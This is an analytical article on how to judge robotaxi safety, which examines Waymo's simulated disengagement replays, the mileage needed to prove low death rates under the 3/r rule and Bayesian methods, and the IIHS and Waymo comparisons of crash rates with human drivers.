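A company can estimate *q* by replaying each takeover in a simulator without the driver's intervention. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, did this for its first report to California. Its drivers had taken control for safety reasons 69 times (Fortune, 2016), and in simulation the car would have made contact with something in 13 of those cases. Google's software would have been at fault in ten of the 13, and two of the 13 involved traffic cones. This gives an estimate for *q* of about 19% for safety-related takeovers.

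*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), a much larger study by Waymo, covers 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. It lists every actual contact, however slight, and every contact that occurred in simulations of what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

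Each replay began at the moment of takeover, with the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data. It ran the software the car had used that day, so later fixes could not improve the result. If the simulated car never crossed the recorded path of another road user, Waymo counted no contact. If it did, the engineers had to simulate the other road user too, because that person had been responding to the safety driver's actions.

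Schwall and colleagues illustrate this with a car that slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross. The safety driver takes over and keeps up the speed, so the motorist behind never brakes. In a naive replay, the test car slows and the motorist, still moving as recorded, drives into it. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded motorist with a model of a human driver that has a reaction time and limits on braking and steering. It calibrated the model on real collisions and near-collisions.

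The study found 47 contacts:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hitting the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

After taking over, the safety driver avoided contact altogether in 27 of the simulated cases and had a real but milder collision in the other two. The actual contacts were mostly other motorists running into the back of Waymo's cars. The simulations add 14 collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, a type that causes about a quarter of deaths on comparable American roads. Five of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle were simulated. Waymo expected none of the 47 contacts to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, although the worst, in which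 a car turned left across the Waymo's path, came close to the next severity class.

Nearly all the contacts involved a mistake by another road user, which Waymo cited in its favour. But safety drivers coped with the same mistakes. The Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove* pointed out that the drivers anticipated danger better than the software in the 29 simulated cases.

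The study provides the terms that California's reports lacked. There were 4.8 simulated contacts per million miles, which correspond to *d* × *q*, and about 3 actual contacts, which correspond to *m*. Adding the two gives an estimate of 7.7 contacts per million miles without safety drivers. The cars had one collision in 65,000 driverless miles, compared with an expected 0.5 at that rate, but this was too few miles to check the estimate.

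Schwall's team found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements, but they counted every switch out of automated mode, whatever the reason. If the 29 simulated contacts made up less than 0.1% of the total, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Under California's narrower definition, Waymo reported one every 13,200 miles that year. Applying the 0.1% rate to the California figure would therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

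Outsiders cannot repeat Waymo's simulations, because the company tested its own software with proprietary models of human behaviour. The models gave a single response to each situation, but real people react at different speeds, and a small difference can decide whether two cars collide. For the head-on case, Waymo assumed that a driver going the wrong way was impaired or tired and would not react. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. Each replay also starts from a takeover, so it cannot reveal a danger that the test driver overlooked.

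Still, this is a much better use of a takeover than adding it to a yearly total. Waymo saves the event as a test for future software and compares the estimated collision rates with human benchmarks when deciding whether cars are ready, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). It considers neither simulation nor road driving sufficient by itself for that decision.

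### From 60,000 miles to a crash rate

Writers without such recordings must get *q* elsewhere. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, start from one Waymo disengagement per 60,000 miles and assume that 2% to 8% of disengagements would have ended in a collision without the driver. Dividing 60,000 by 0.08 and by 0.02 gives one crash every 750,000 to 3 million miles, or 0.3 to 1.3 per million miles. They compare this favourably with 2.1 per million for human drivers.

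The division is correct, but neither input is reliable. Chen and colleagues call the 2–8% range "industry estimates" based on Waymo's simulations, but they cite the general address of Waymo's safety pages, so a reader cannot find out which takeovers the range covers or how many there were. They also describe the range as the share of "critical" disengagements that would end in a collision, then apply it to all the disengagements in their table.

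The paper that gives the 60,000-mile figure has more serious errors. Its table shows Waymo improving steadily from 2020 to 2023, with 63 disengagements in 2021, when the company had 292. The 7,139,492 test miles it gives for 2023 match the 7.14 million driverless miles in a crash study cited on the next page, so it seems to confuse supervised testing with driverless service. It attributes that crash study to *Nature Medicine*, although the study appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It also dates Uber's fatal crash in Tempe to October 2018, although the date in the title of the official report, which it lists as a reference, is March.

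Other inputs produce very different answers. The table below also uses Waymo's California average for 2025 and the 19% from Google's first report:

| Miles per disengagement | Share ending in collision | Miles per collision | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 2% | 3,000,000 | 0.3 |
| 60,000 | 8% | 750,000 | 1.3 |
| 60,000 | 19% | 318,000 | 3.1 |
| 19,234 | 2% | 962,000 | 1.0 |
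| 19,234 | 8% | 240,000 | 4.2 |
| 19,234 | 19% | 102,000 | 9.8 |

The highest result is about 30 times the lowest, and the human figure of 2.1 lies between them. The last row is no more reliable than the first. Google's 19% comes from software that is now more than a decade old, and covers only takeovers that drivers made for safety reasons. It was probably out of date by 2019. Multiplying it by Waymo's California rate for that year, 76 disengagements per million miles, gives about 14 collisions per million miles, three times the 4.8 that Waymo found by simulation in Arizona. Different roads could explain some of that gap, but if so, a value of *q* from one place is a poor guide to another.

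The calculation also leaves out *m*, the collisions that happen without a takeover, which made up 18 of the 47 contacts in Arizona. The human figure of 2.1 covers crashes reported to the police, whereas Waymo counted any contact in its simulations, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car.

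## What miles without a serious crash can prove

Once a company removes the safety driver, outsiders can compare the fleet's crashes with its miles without having to estimate how many crashes the driver prevented. How much a clean record proves depends mainly on how rare that type of crash is. A million miles without any crash is fair evidence about the rate of everyday collisions but almost no evidence about the rate of deaths.

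### The 3/r rule

Suppose a fleet has the same small chance *r* of a serious crash in every mile, and a crash in one mile makes a crash in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of driving one mile safely is 1 − *r*, so the chance of driving *n* miles safely is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*rn*)

A fleet with a crash rate of *r* or worse would therefore complete *n* clean miles with a probability of at most exp(−*rn*). If that probability is only 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than *r*, and statisticians call this 95% confidence. Setting exp(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, which is about 3, so

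*n* ≈ 3/*r*

The rule also works in reverse. After *n* clean miles, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to robotaxis in *Driving to safety*. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time of the paper, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes.

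Fortune quoted Paddock at the time as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. She was right about deaths but not about injuries, because by the same rule a fleet needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing the 275-million-mile test by luck. Safer fleets can fail it. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and one with a fifth of the human rate has a 55% chance.

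The test can allow for deaths if the fleet drives more miles. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one death, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three, so a fleet with one death would need 435 million miles to support the same claim.

### Showing that a fleet is safer

Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles to demonstrate the difference. Over that distance, there would be about 54 deaths at the human rate and about 43 at the safer fleet's rate. Chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by its square root, about 6.6. The gap of 11 deaths is about 1.6 times as large, just enough for 95% confidence.

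But the fleet would have more than its average number of deaths about half the time, and would then miss the mark. Driving 5 billion miles therefore gives a truly safer fleet only a 50% chance of proving it. For an 80% chance it needs just over 11 billion miles, the distance that Kalra and Paddock give in the summary table of their final version:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
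|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the human one, with a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if similar to the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements are much harder to prove. For a fleet only 5% safer than human drivers, the mileage needed to prove a lower death rate (the last figure in the deaths column) would rise to 215 billion miles. Larger improvements take far fewer miles to prove, but Kalra and Paddock found that a 100-car fleet still could not practically prove any reduction in deaths between 5% and 90%.

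Robotaxi fleets have since grown beyond that assumption. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but it would need 24 years to drive 5 billion miles and more than 50 to drive 11 billion.

Kalra and Paddock considered their estimates of the required mileage optimistic. They treated the human death rate as fixed and known, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If it falls further while a fleet is being tested, the fleet will have to beat a lower rate. A regulator could make the task easier by asking only for evidence that the cars are not much worse than human drivers. Showing a death rate below twice the human one, for example, would take about 137 million miles without a death.

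### What 50,000 miles can show

The California DMV's 2026 rules require much less driving than any of this. The minimum is 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, or 500,000 miles in each phase for heavy vehicles.

If a car completes 50,000 miles without a crash, the 3/*r* rule shows only that its crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles. Human drivers have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to one 2026 estimate, which is about a fifteenth of that limit. A fleet would need about 740,000 miles without a crash to show that it matched human drivers even on these relatively common crashes. During testing with a safety driver, the limit applies only to the car and driver together.

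Crashes are so rare over this distance that good and bad cars can easily have the same record:

| Car's crash rate | Expected crashes in 50,000 miles | Chance of no crash |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of the human rate | 0.04 | 96% |
| Same as human drivers | 0.2 | 82% |
| 5 times the human rate | 1.0 | 36% |
| 15 times the human rate | 3.0 | 5% |

A car five times as dangerous as a human driver would get through a phase without a crash more than a third of the time. One crash would not prove much either, since nearly a fifth of cars as safe as human drivers would have at least one.

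The requirement makes more sense as a way to measure common problems. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating the rate of any event to within 20% takes about 96 occurrences. To occur that often in 50,000 miles, an event must happen at least once every 520 miles or so. A newcomer whose cars stopped for remote assistance at Waymo's California rate, 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, would have about 245 stops in one phase, enough to estimate the rate to within about 13%. If the system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking in the DMV's new reports are common enough, 50,000 miles will be enough to measure them too.

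The rule also stops a company from putting an empty car on the road after only a few demonstration drives. But a large company could meet it easily. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would complete a phase in 20 hours. Almost all the evidence that the car will not kill anyone has to come from the safety case.

### Counting what engineers already know

The 3/*r* rule leaves out everything engineers learned about a car before it went on the road, but Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the road record. When failures are very rare, the record changes the prior only slowly, so the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone could justify a complete prior for a car's chance of killing someone.

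The conservative Bayesian method of Zhao and colleagues requires only three numbers from the assessor. The first is an engineering goal, which in their example is a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers. The second is the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car meets this goal. The third is the lowest death rate any car could achieve, given that tyres and engines sometimes fail. They set this at one death per 10¹⁵ miles.

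Many priors fit these three numbers. The method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the car after the road test, so the result does not depend on a favorable choice of prior. With a clean record, this worst-case prior allows only two possibilities, that the car exactly meets the engineering goal or that its rate is very slightly worse than the one the company is trying to rule out.

Suppose the company wants to show that its car is no deadlier than human drivers and the assessor starts with 90% confidence in the goal. The odds are then 9 to 1 that the car is safe. Since 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, the road test has to improve the odds by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1. A clean record favours the safe possibility because the dangerous car would have been more likely to kill someone. After *n* clean miles the odds have improved by

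exp((*p* − *ε*)*n*)

where *p* is the human death rate and *ε* is the engineering goal, both per mile. This factor reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's distance. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds are 1 to 9 and have to improve 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. At 50% the method requires about 273 million miles, nearly the same as RAND's.

An assessor who started with 95% confidence would need no road miles, so the source of that prior confidence matters a great deal. Zhao's group suggests basing it on evidence from simulation and on the record of similar systems that engineers had checked in similar ways. The group also suggests relying on simple safety subsystems, such as a monitor that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a monitor by conventional methods if it does not use machine learning.

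Even with that evidence, 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a lot to assume before it has driven on public roads. A speeding driver can still hit a faultless car, so the goal is more plausible for deaths that the car causes than for all deaths in crashes that involve it.

The method reacts strongly to a death. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company whose car has killed someone but which can find no design fault, puts the death down to bad luck and asks to continue testing. Putting one death into their formula gives the total miles needed to support the original claim, that the car is no deadlier than human drivers:

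| Method | Miles with no deaths | Miles with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 3/*r* rule and its extension | 275 million | 435 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

When prior confidence is strong, one death multiplies the required distance by more than 20, because the death changes which prior is worst. In the new worst prior, the safe possibility is a car at the floor. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death makes that possibility look very unlikely.

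The size of this penalty depends on a floor on the death rate that seems too low. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so one death per 10¹⁵ miles would mean about one death nationwide every 330 years. Tyre failures alone must kill more people than that. Raising the floor to one death per 100 billion miles, still about 1,000 times better than human drivers, would cut the distance required after one death from 1.56 billion miles to about 710 million. Even with the higher floor, a single death would set a company back more if it had relied on strong prior confidence to reduce its testing.

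### Where the assumptions fail

Both methods assume a constant failure rate. If some streets are more dangerous than others, the 3/*r* rule still sets a limit on the average rate, but only while the mix of driving stays the same.

Waymo keeps changing the mix of driving conditions its cars face. In June 2026, it described expanding into "more complex environments including airport service", and in August it was preparing to test driverless cars on Dallas freeways, according to its blog.

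The assumption that miles are independent fails when one event affects several cars. On 16 November 2026, two Waymo cars were waiting at a junction in Phoenix when an oncoming vehicle hit one of them and pushed it into the other, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. The crash left one person with life-threatening injuries, reportedly the driver of the oncoming vehicle. Waymo counts crashed vehicles in its safety comparisons, so a single crash like this can add two to its total.

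Shared software could have a larger effect, because the same fault can appear in every car in the fleet. Suppose deaths come in groups of three, perhaps because a storm exposes the same fault in several cars on the same night. A fleet with a given death rate then has a third as many fatal events, so it needs three times as many clean miles, 9/*r* instead of 3/*r*. It would have to drive about 825 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Nobody has enough data to know how strongly robotaxi deaths would cluster.

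The least realistic assumption is that the software stays the same, as Kalra and Paddock recognised in 2016. They expected companies to improve their cars as testing revealed faults, and warned that proving safety might then take even more miles. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles at the company's reported weekly rate. A month without a death would then show only that the new version's death rate was probably below about 17 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

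Pooling miles from different versions keeps the limit valid only if no update makes the car more dangerous. Zhao's group notes that a simple safety subsystem might keep the overall failure rate steady while the machine-learning software changes, and that an earlier study found roughly constant accident rates over time. But the group does not think this finding justifies assuming a constant rate. It has extended its method to new software and new cities, where any doubt that the change is safe can require more miles.

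New hardware raises the same problem. Despite its earlier miles in other cars, Waymo put a specialist aboard when it began testing its automation in a new car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, in July 2026.

### Waymo's miles and the deaths so far

Waymo reported 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026. If it kept driving at least 4 million miles a week, its total reached roughly 360 million by early December.

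The June figure is close to RAND's 275 million. Under the assumptions above, that many miles without a death would have been almost enough to show that Waymo's death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. But Waymo's cars have been involved in at least three fatal crashes, two of them before July 2026.

In January 2025, a Waymo was involved in a multi-vehicle crash in San Francisco with a Tesla reportedly travelling at about 98 miles per hour, according to *Waymo Crash Data*, a page by the law firm DAM Firm. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

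In September 2025, an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn into a car park and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road, according to the federal crash narrative reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Boing Boing (2025) reported that another car then ran over and killed the rider, and that its driver fled.

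The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026. Police said a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

In each of these accounts, another road user set off the crash and the Waymo is not blamed, but the Tempe account relies partly on the company's own description. Less severe crashes also fit this pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or triggered an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

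The human rate of 1.09 includes people killed by somebody else's mistake. If Waymo's record is clean only because it leaves out deaths that Waymo did not cause, a fair comparison would also remove such deaths from the human rate. The lower benchmark would require more miles to test.

Counting every fatal crash is simpler. Waymo's cars were involved in two over 271.3 million miles, or 0.74 per 100 million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 2.7. Waymo's true rate could therefore be less than a tenth of the human figure or more than double it. Including Dallas and the estimated miles since June gives about 0.8 per 100 million, which is just as uncertain.

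The human benchmark is also too low for this comparison because it counts deaths, while Waymo's figure counts involvement in fatal crashes. A crash between two cars can involve both of them but kill only one person. Even if the right benchmark were twice as high, two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would not quite show, with 95% confidence, that Waymo did better. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not report them separately.

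Injuries are common enough to give a much clearer result. The table below converts Waymo's published rates into approximate numbers of crashes, and uses the national death rate for the last row:

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | About 180 | About 1,020 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 3 | About 58 |
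| Fatal crashes | At least 2 | About 3 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between Waymo's three serious crashes and the 58 expected from the human benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's count extends only to about nine. The comparison still depends on the benchmark's accuracy, but the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the advantage to disappear.

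Fewer serious injuries should mean fewer deaths, because many of the same crashes cause both. Waymo also points out that its cars are designed to avoid speeding and cannot be drunk or distracted. When Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations can test how the software handles situations in which people died, but they leave out any new kind of fatal crash that the software might cause.

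The reduction in deaths could still be smaller than the reduction in injuries. A robotaxi that avoids nearly all the crashes it would cause can be hit by a driver going 98 miles per hour. Such crashes could make up a larger share of its remaining serious crashes, and they are unusually likely to kill someone.

Waymo has had three fatal crashes and would need to drive about 711 million miles in total, without a fourth, to show that its fatal crash rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. That is roughly 350 million more miles than it had probably driven by early December. If its true rate is the 0.8 per 100 million miles observed so far, it has only about a 6% chance of driving those additional miles without another fatal crash.

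## Comparing robotaxi crash rates with those of human drivers

Waymo's robotaxis have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison may still be unfair. It uses crash counts and mileage for both robotaxis and human drivers. These four numbers come from separate records with different rules, which researchers have to reconcile. Depending on how they do so, the same Waymo cars can look much better than human drivers or considerably worse.

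### Counting the robotaxis' crashes

NHTSA wrote the Standing General Order mainly to find defects and decide on recalls. According to Teoh and colleagues, the order originally had two parts. One covered crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user was involved. The other covered nearly everything else, including alleged damage and any physical contact, and one company filed a report because its car had scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

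The file also contains many more records than crashes. General Motors and Cruise both reported every Cruise crash, because the order named both companies. Transdev, the contractor that handled Waymo's test drivers, duplicated Waymo's reports on supervised cars, and companies often filed updates as new records. For July 2021 to December 2024, Teoh's team found 1,692 records describing 977 incidents, so counting the rows would have overstated the total by 73%.

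Some of the 977 incidents are not evidence of how well the automation drives on public roads. In 107 of them a person was driving, which the order's 30-second window allows. There were 88 that happened off public roads, for instance in garages and hotel driveways, and 76 that were not really crashes. A few incidents fell into more than one of these groups.

Teoh's team judged 78% of the crashes it kept too minor to be police-reportable. The higher damage threshold of June 2025 could have removed up to that share if it had applied earlier. The real effect would probably have been smaller because, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, a light bump can break an expensive sensor and push the damage over a threshold that an ordinary car would stay under.

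Counts of injury and airbag crashes are more consistent over time than the total, because companies had to report these crashes before and after the change. Even for these crashes, the amendment caused researchers a small problem by removing the zip code from the form. NHTSA restored the zip code in September.

### Counting the human drivers' crashes

Crash figures for human drivers come from police reports, which miss many crashes. NHTSA researchers estimate that more than half of all crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, go unreported to police. Quoted figures for minor crashes vary. On one page, Waymo cites the same NHTSA report for two estimates of the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% in one answer and 69.7% in another.

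Researchers have accounted for missing reports by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, or by removing from the robotaxi total the crashes that a person would not have reported. They have also restricted the comparison to crashes that people nearly always report, such as those that set off an airbag, though this leaves fewer cases to analyse. For the slightest contacts, no human benchmark is good enough to show even whether robotaxis or human drivers have the lower crash rate.

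Another common mistake is to compare crashed vehicles per mile with crashes per mile. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts vehicles, because the company divides its own cars' crashes by its own cars' miles. Comparing that rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes the fleet look about 1.7 times as bad as it should.

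The lowest and highest published human crash rates below differ by a factor of 34, mostly because the researchers counted different things. The San Francisco rows are from a University of Michigan study of ride-hail drivers that Cruise used as its benchmark, as described in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024).

| Human benchmark | Per million miles |
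|---|---|
| Crashes reported to police, whole US, 2022 | 1.9 |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes, whole US, 2022 | 3.3 |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes, Waymo's areas without freeways, 2021–2024 | 4.06 |
| Ride-hail crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, San Francisco | 11.8 |
| All ride-hail crashes, San Francisco | 65 |

Chen and Shladover think the ride-hail crash rates are too high. The ride-hail study merged two datasets from overlapping groups of cars and may have counted some crashes twice. Its researchers had also identified a "high confidence" crash rate for a small part of the city but used a different, higher rate for the whole city. Cruise relied on that benchmark when it claimed to have had 65% fewer collisions than human drivers.

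Crash rates also vary by location within a city. Suppose people do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, where they crash twice per million miles, and 20% downtown, where they crash six times per million miles. Their average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, people driving the same mix of streets would crash 4.8 times per million miles. A fleet that crashes 3.5 times per million miles would then have a rate 25% higher than the city average but 27% lower than that of people driving the same mix of streets.

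Waymo corrects for this by dividing each area into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by how much its own cars drive there. It cannot do the same for the time of day, because the public figures on human mileage are annual averages.

### From 977 incidents to 64 crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published the most complete outside comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger decided which robotaxi crashes were police-reportable by reading the narratives in the companies' federal reports. They disregarded the high cost of the vehicles' sensors and the fact that a company owned the vehicles. They counted a crash as police-reportable if an airbag deployed. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers usually assumed that no police report would have followed.

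The three researchers accepted a classification when two of them agreed on it, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They could also answer "maybe", which they counted as a yes.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records in the federal file | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation driving and a usable narrative | 736 |
| Police-reportable, including the maybes | 159 |
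| Of these, Waymo's | 89 |
| Of these, in driverless operation | 64 |

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles during the period, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human benchmark divides about 900,000 crash involvements, taken from police data in California, Arizona and Texas, by 222 billion miles of driving in the same urban areas. It excludes interstates and freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. The human rate was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate. The 95% confidence interval is 0.25 to 0.40, which corresponds to 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Waymo's advantage varied a good deal between cities.

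Waymo did better still on injuries, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. For particular kinds of crash the counts are often tiny:

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Vehicle behind ran into Waymo | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| T-bone or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
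| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The cyclist ratio is the only one in the table above 1, but it is based on only three Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 2.5 such crashes over the same distance. With two crashes, Waymo's ratio would have been 0.79. The federal order also required a report of any crash with a cyclist, even a minor one, so the robotaxi data probably include less severe crashes than the police data do. The figure is not good evidence that Waymo is worse around cyclists, but 50 million miles were too few to show that it is better.

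### How far the 68% can be trusted

The judgement about which crashes a person would report does an enormous amount of work in this study. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes among the 736, and the result depends on how many of them count:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those judged clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
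| Those and the maybes, as in the study | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All of them | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is the comparison a hasty reader of the federal data would make. It is unfair because it counts every robotaxi crash, even one that only scuffs a bumper, but only those human crashes that were reported to the police. Still, it shows why the coding is open to doubt. The companies wrote the narratives, nearly all of which are partly redacted, and phrases such as "minor damage" can mean many things.

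Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against signs in the federal data that the police had become involved. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of those they had judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. The percentages fall in the expected order, and the 68% suggests that, if anything, they counted too many robotaxi crashes as reportable.

Only very large errors would erase Waymo's advantage over human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. To reach that number, the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they set aside, or 45%. Alternatively, Waymo's cars would have to have driven only about 16 million miles, instead of the 50 million the company itself reported.

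Smaller biases are harder to rule out. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. Waymo's cars may drive more at night, when human drivers also crash more often. If so, the human benchmark is too low and the study understates Waymo's advantage. Or the cars' advantage over human drivers may be smaller in the dark. Without mileage by time of day for both groups, we can't tell which explanation is right.

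Even with freeways left out, the roads also differed in speed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with only 8% of the human crashes, although the police data gave no limit for about a quarter of the human crashes. People also drove on fast arterial roads, where a crash is more likely to hurt someone, so the comparison probably favors Waymo more on injury crashes than on crashes overall.

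The human crash rates also covered larger areas than Waymo served. The San Francisco area included Oakland and other places where Waymo did not then operate. Crowded districts usually have higher crash rates, so using the wider area probably lowered the human rate and made the comparison stricter for Waymo. Some official estimates of human mileage jumped in 2024, perhaps because of an error, but the researchers found that this made little difference to the overall result.

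Empty cars complicate the comparison because a crash with fewer people in it has fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymos that crashed, 31 had nobody inside. Six of those 31 crashes had a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the Waymo had passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others, the total with a known or possible injury would have been about 29 instead of 21. The rate would rise from 0.42 to 0.58 per million miles, still about a third of the human rate of 1.71 on the same definition.

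That correction is crude, because empty and occupied cars may crash in different places. It may also be unnecessary, because injuries really are lower when a car drives itself to a charging depot with nobody aboard to get hurt. That benefit would shrink if empty robotaxis added a lot of traffic.

The 68% reduction is also relative to a human benchmark that includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with a good driver. Waymo tests its software in simulation against a model of a sober, attentive driver, but no one knows how many real miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. They would need to crash about a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo in this study.

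### Waymo's own comparisons

Waymo's researchers had earlier reached similar conclusions using a different method. In a 2024 paper covering 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark, according to the literature review in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Their 2025 paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and broke it down by crash type. The reductions were especially large for collisions at junctions and crashes that involved no other vehicle.

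The IIHS study took its Waymo mileage from that 2025 paper, so the two cover much of the same driving, and their miles can't be added together as separate evidence. A different group, with a different way of handling unreported crashes, got roughly the same answer from largely the same record. The two groups also had some prior connection, since Teoh and Kidd had written a checklist of good practice for such studies with Waymo researchers and others.

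Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million miles to June 2026 and came out that September. They follow the method of the 2025 paper. To match police data, the company leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and those in which the car was sitting in a legal parking space. It puts its rate of injury crashes 82% below the human one, and the longer record allows a better look at individual types:

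| Crashes with a reported injury, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The cyclist result here is far better than the one in the IIHS study and is based on a much longer distance, though it counts only crashes with a reported injury. The front-to-rear result is the weakest in the table. These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total of about 180, and in the IIHS data the Waymo was usually the car hit from behind. Being hit by others is harder for software to prevent than hitting them, but how abruptly the car brakes and where it stops can still affect how often it happens.

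The 82% is very close to the 81% that Teoh's team found for injury crashes, but the rates underneath are nothing alike:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

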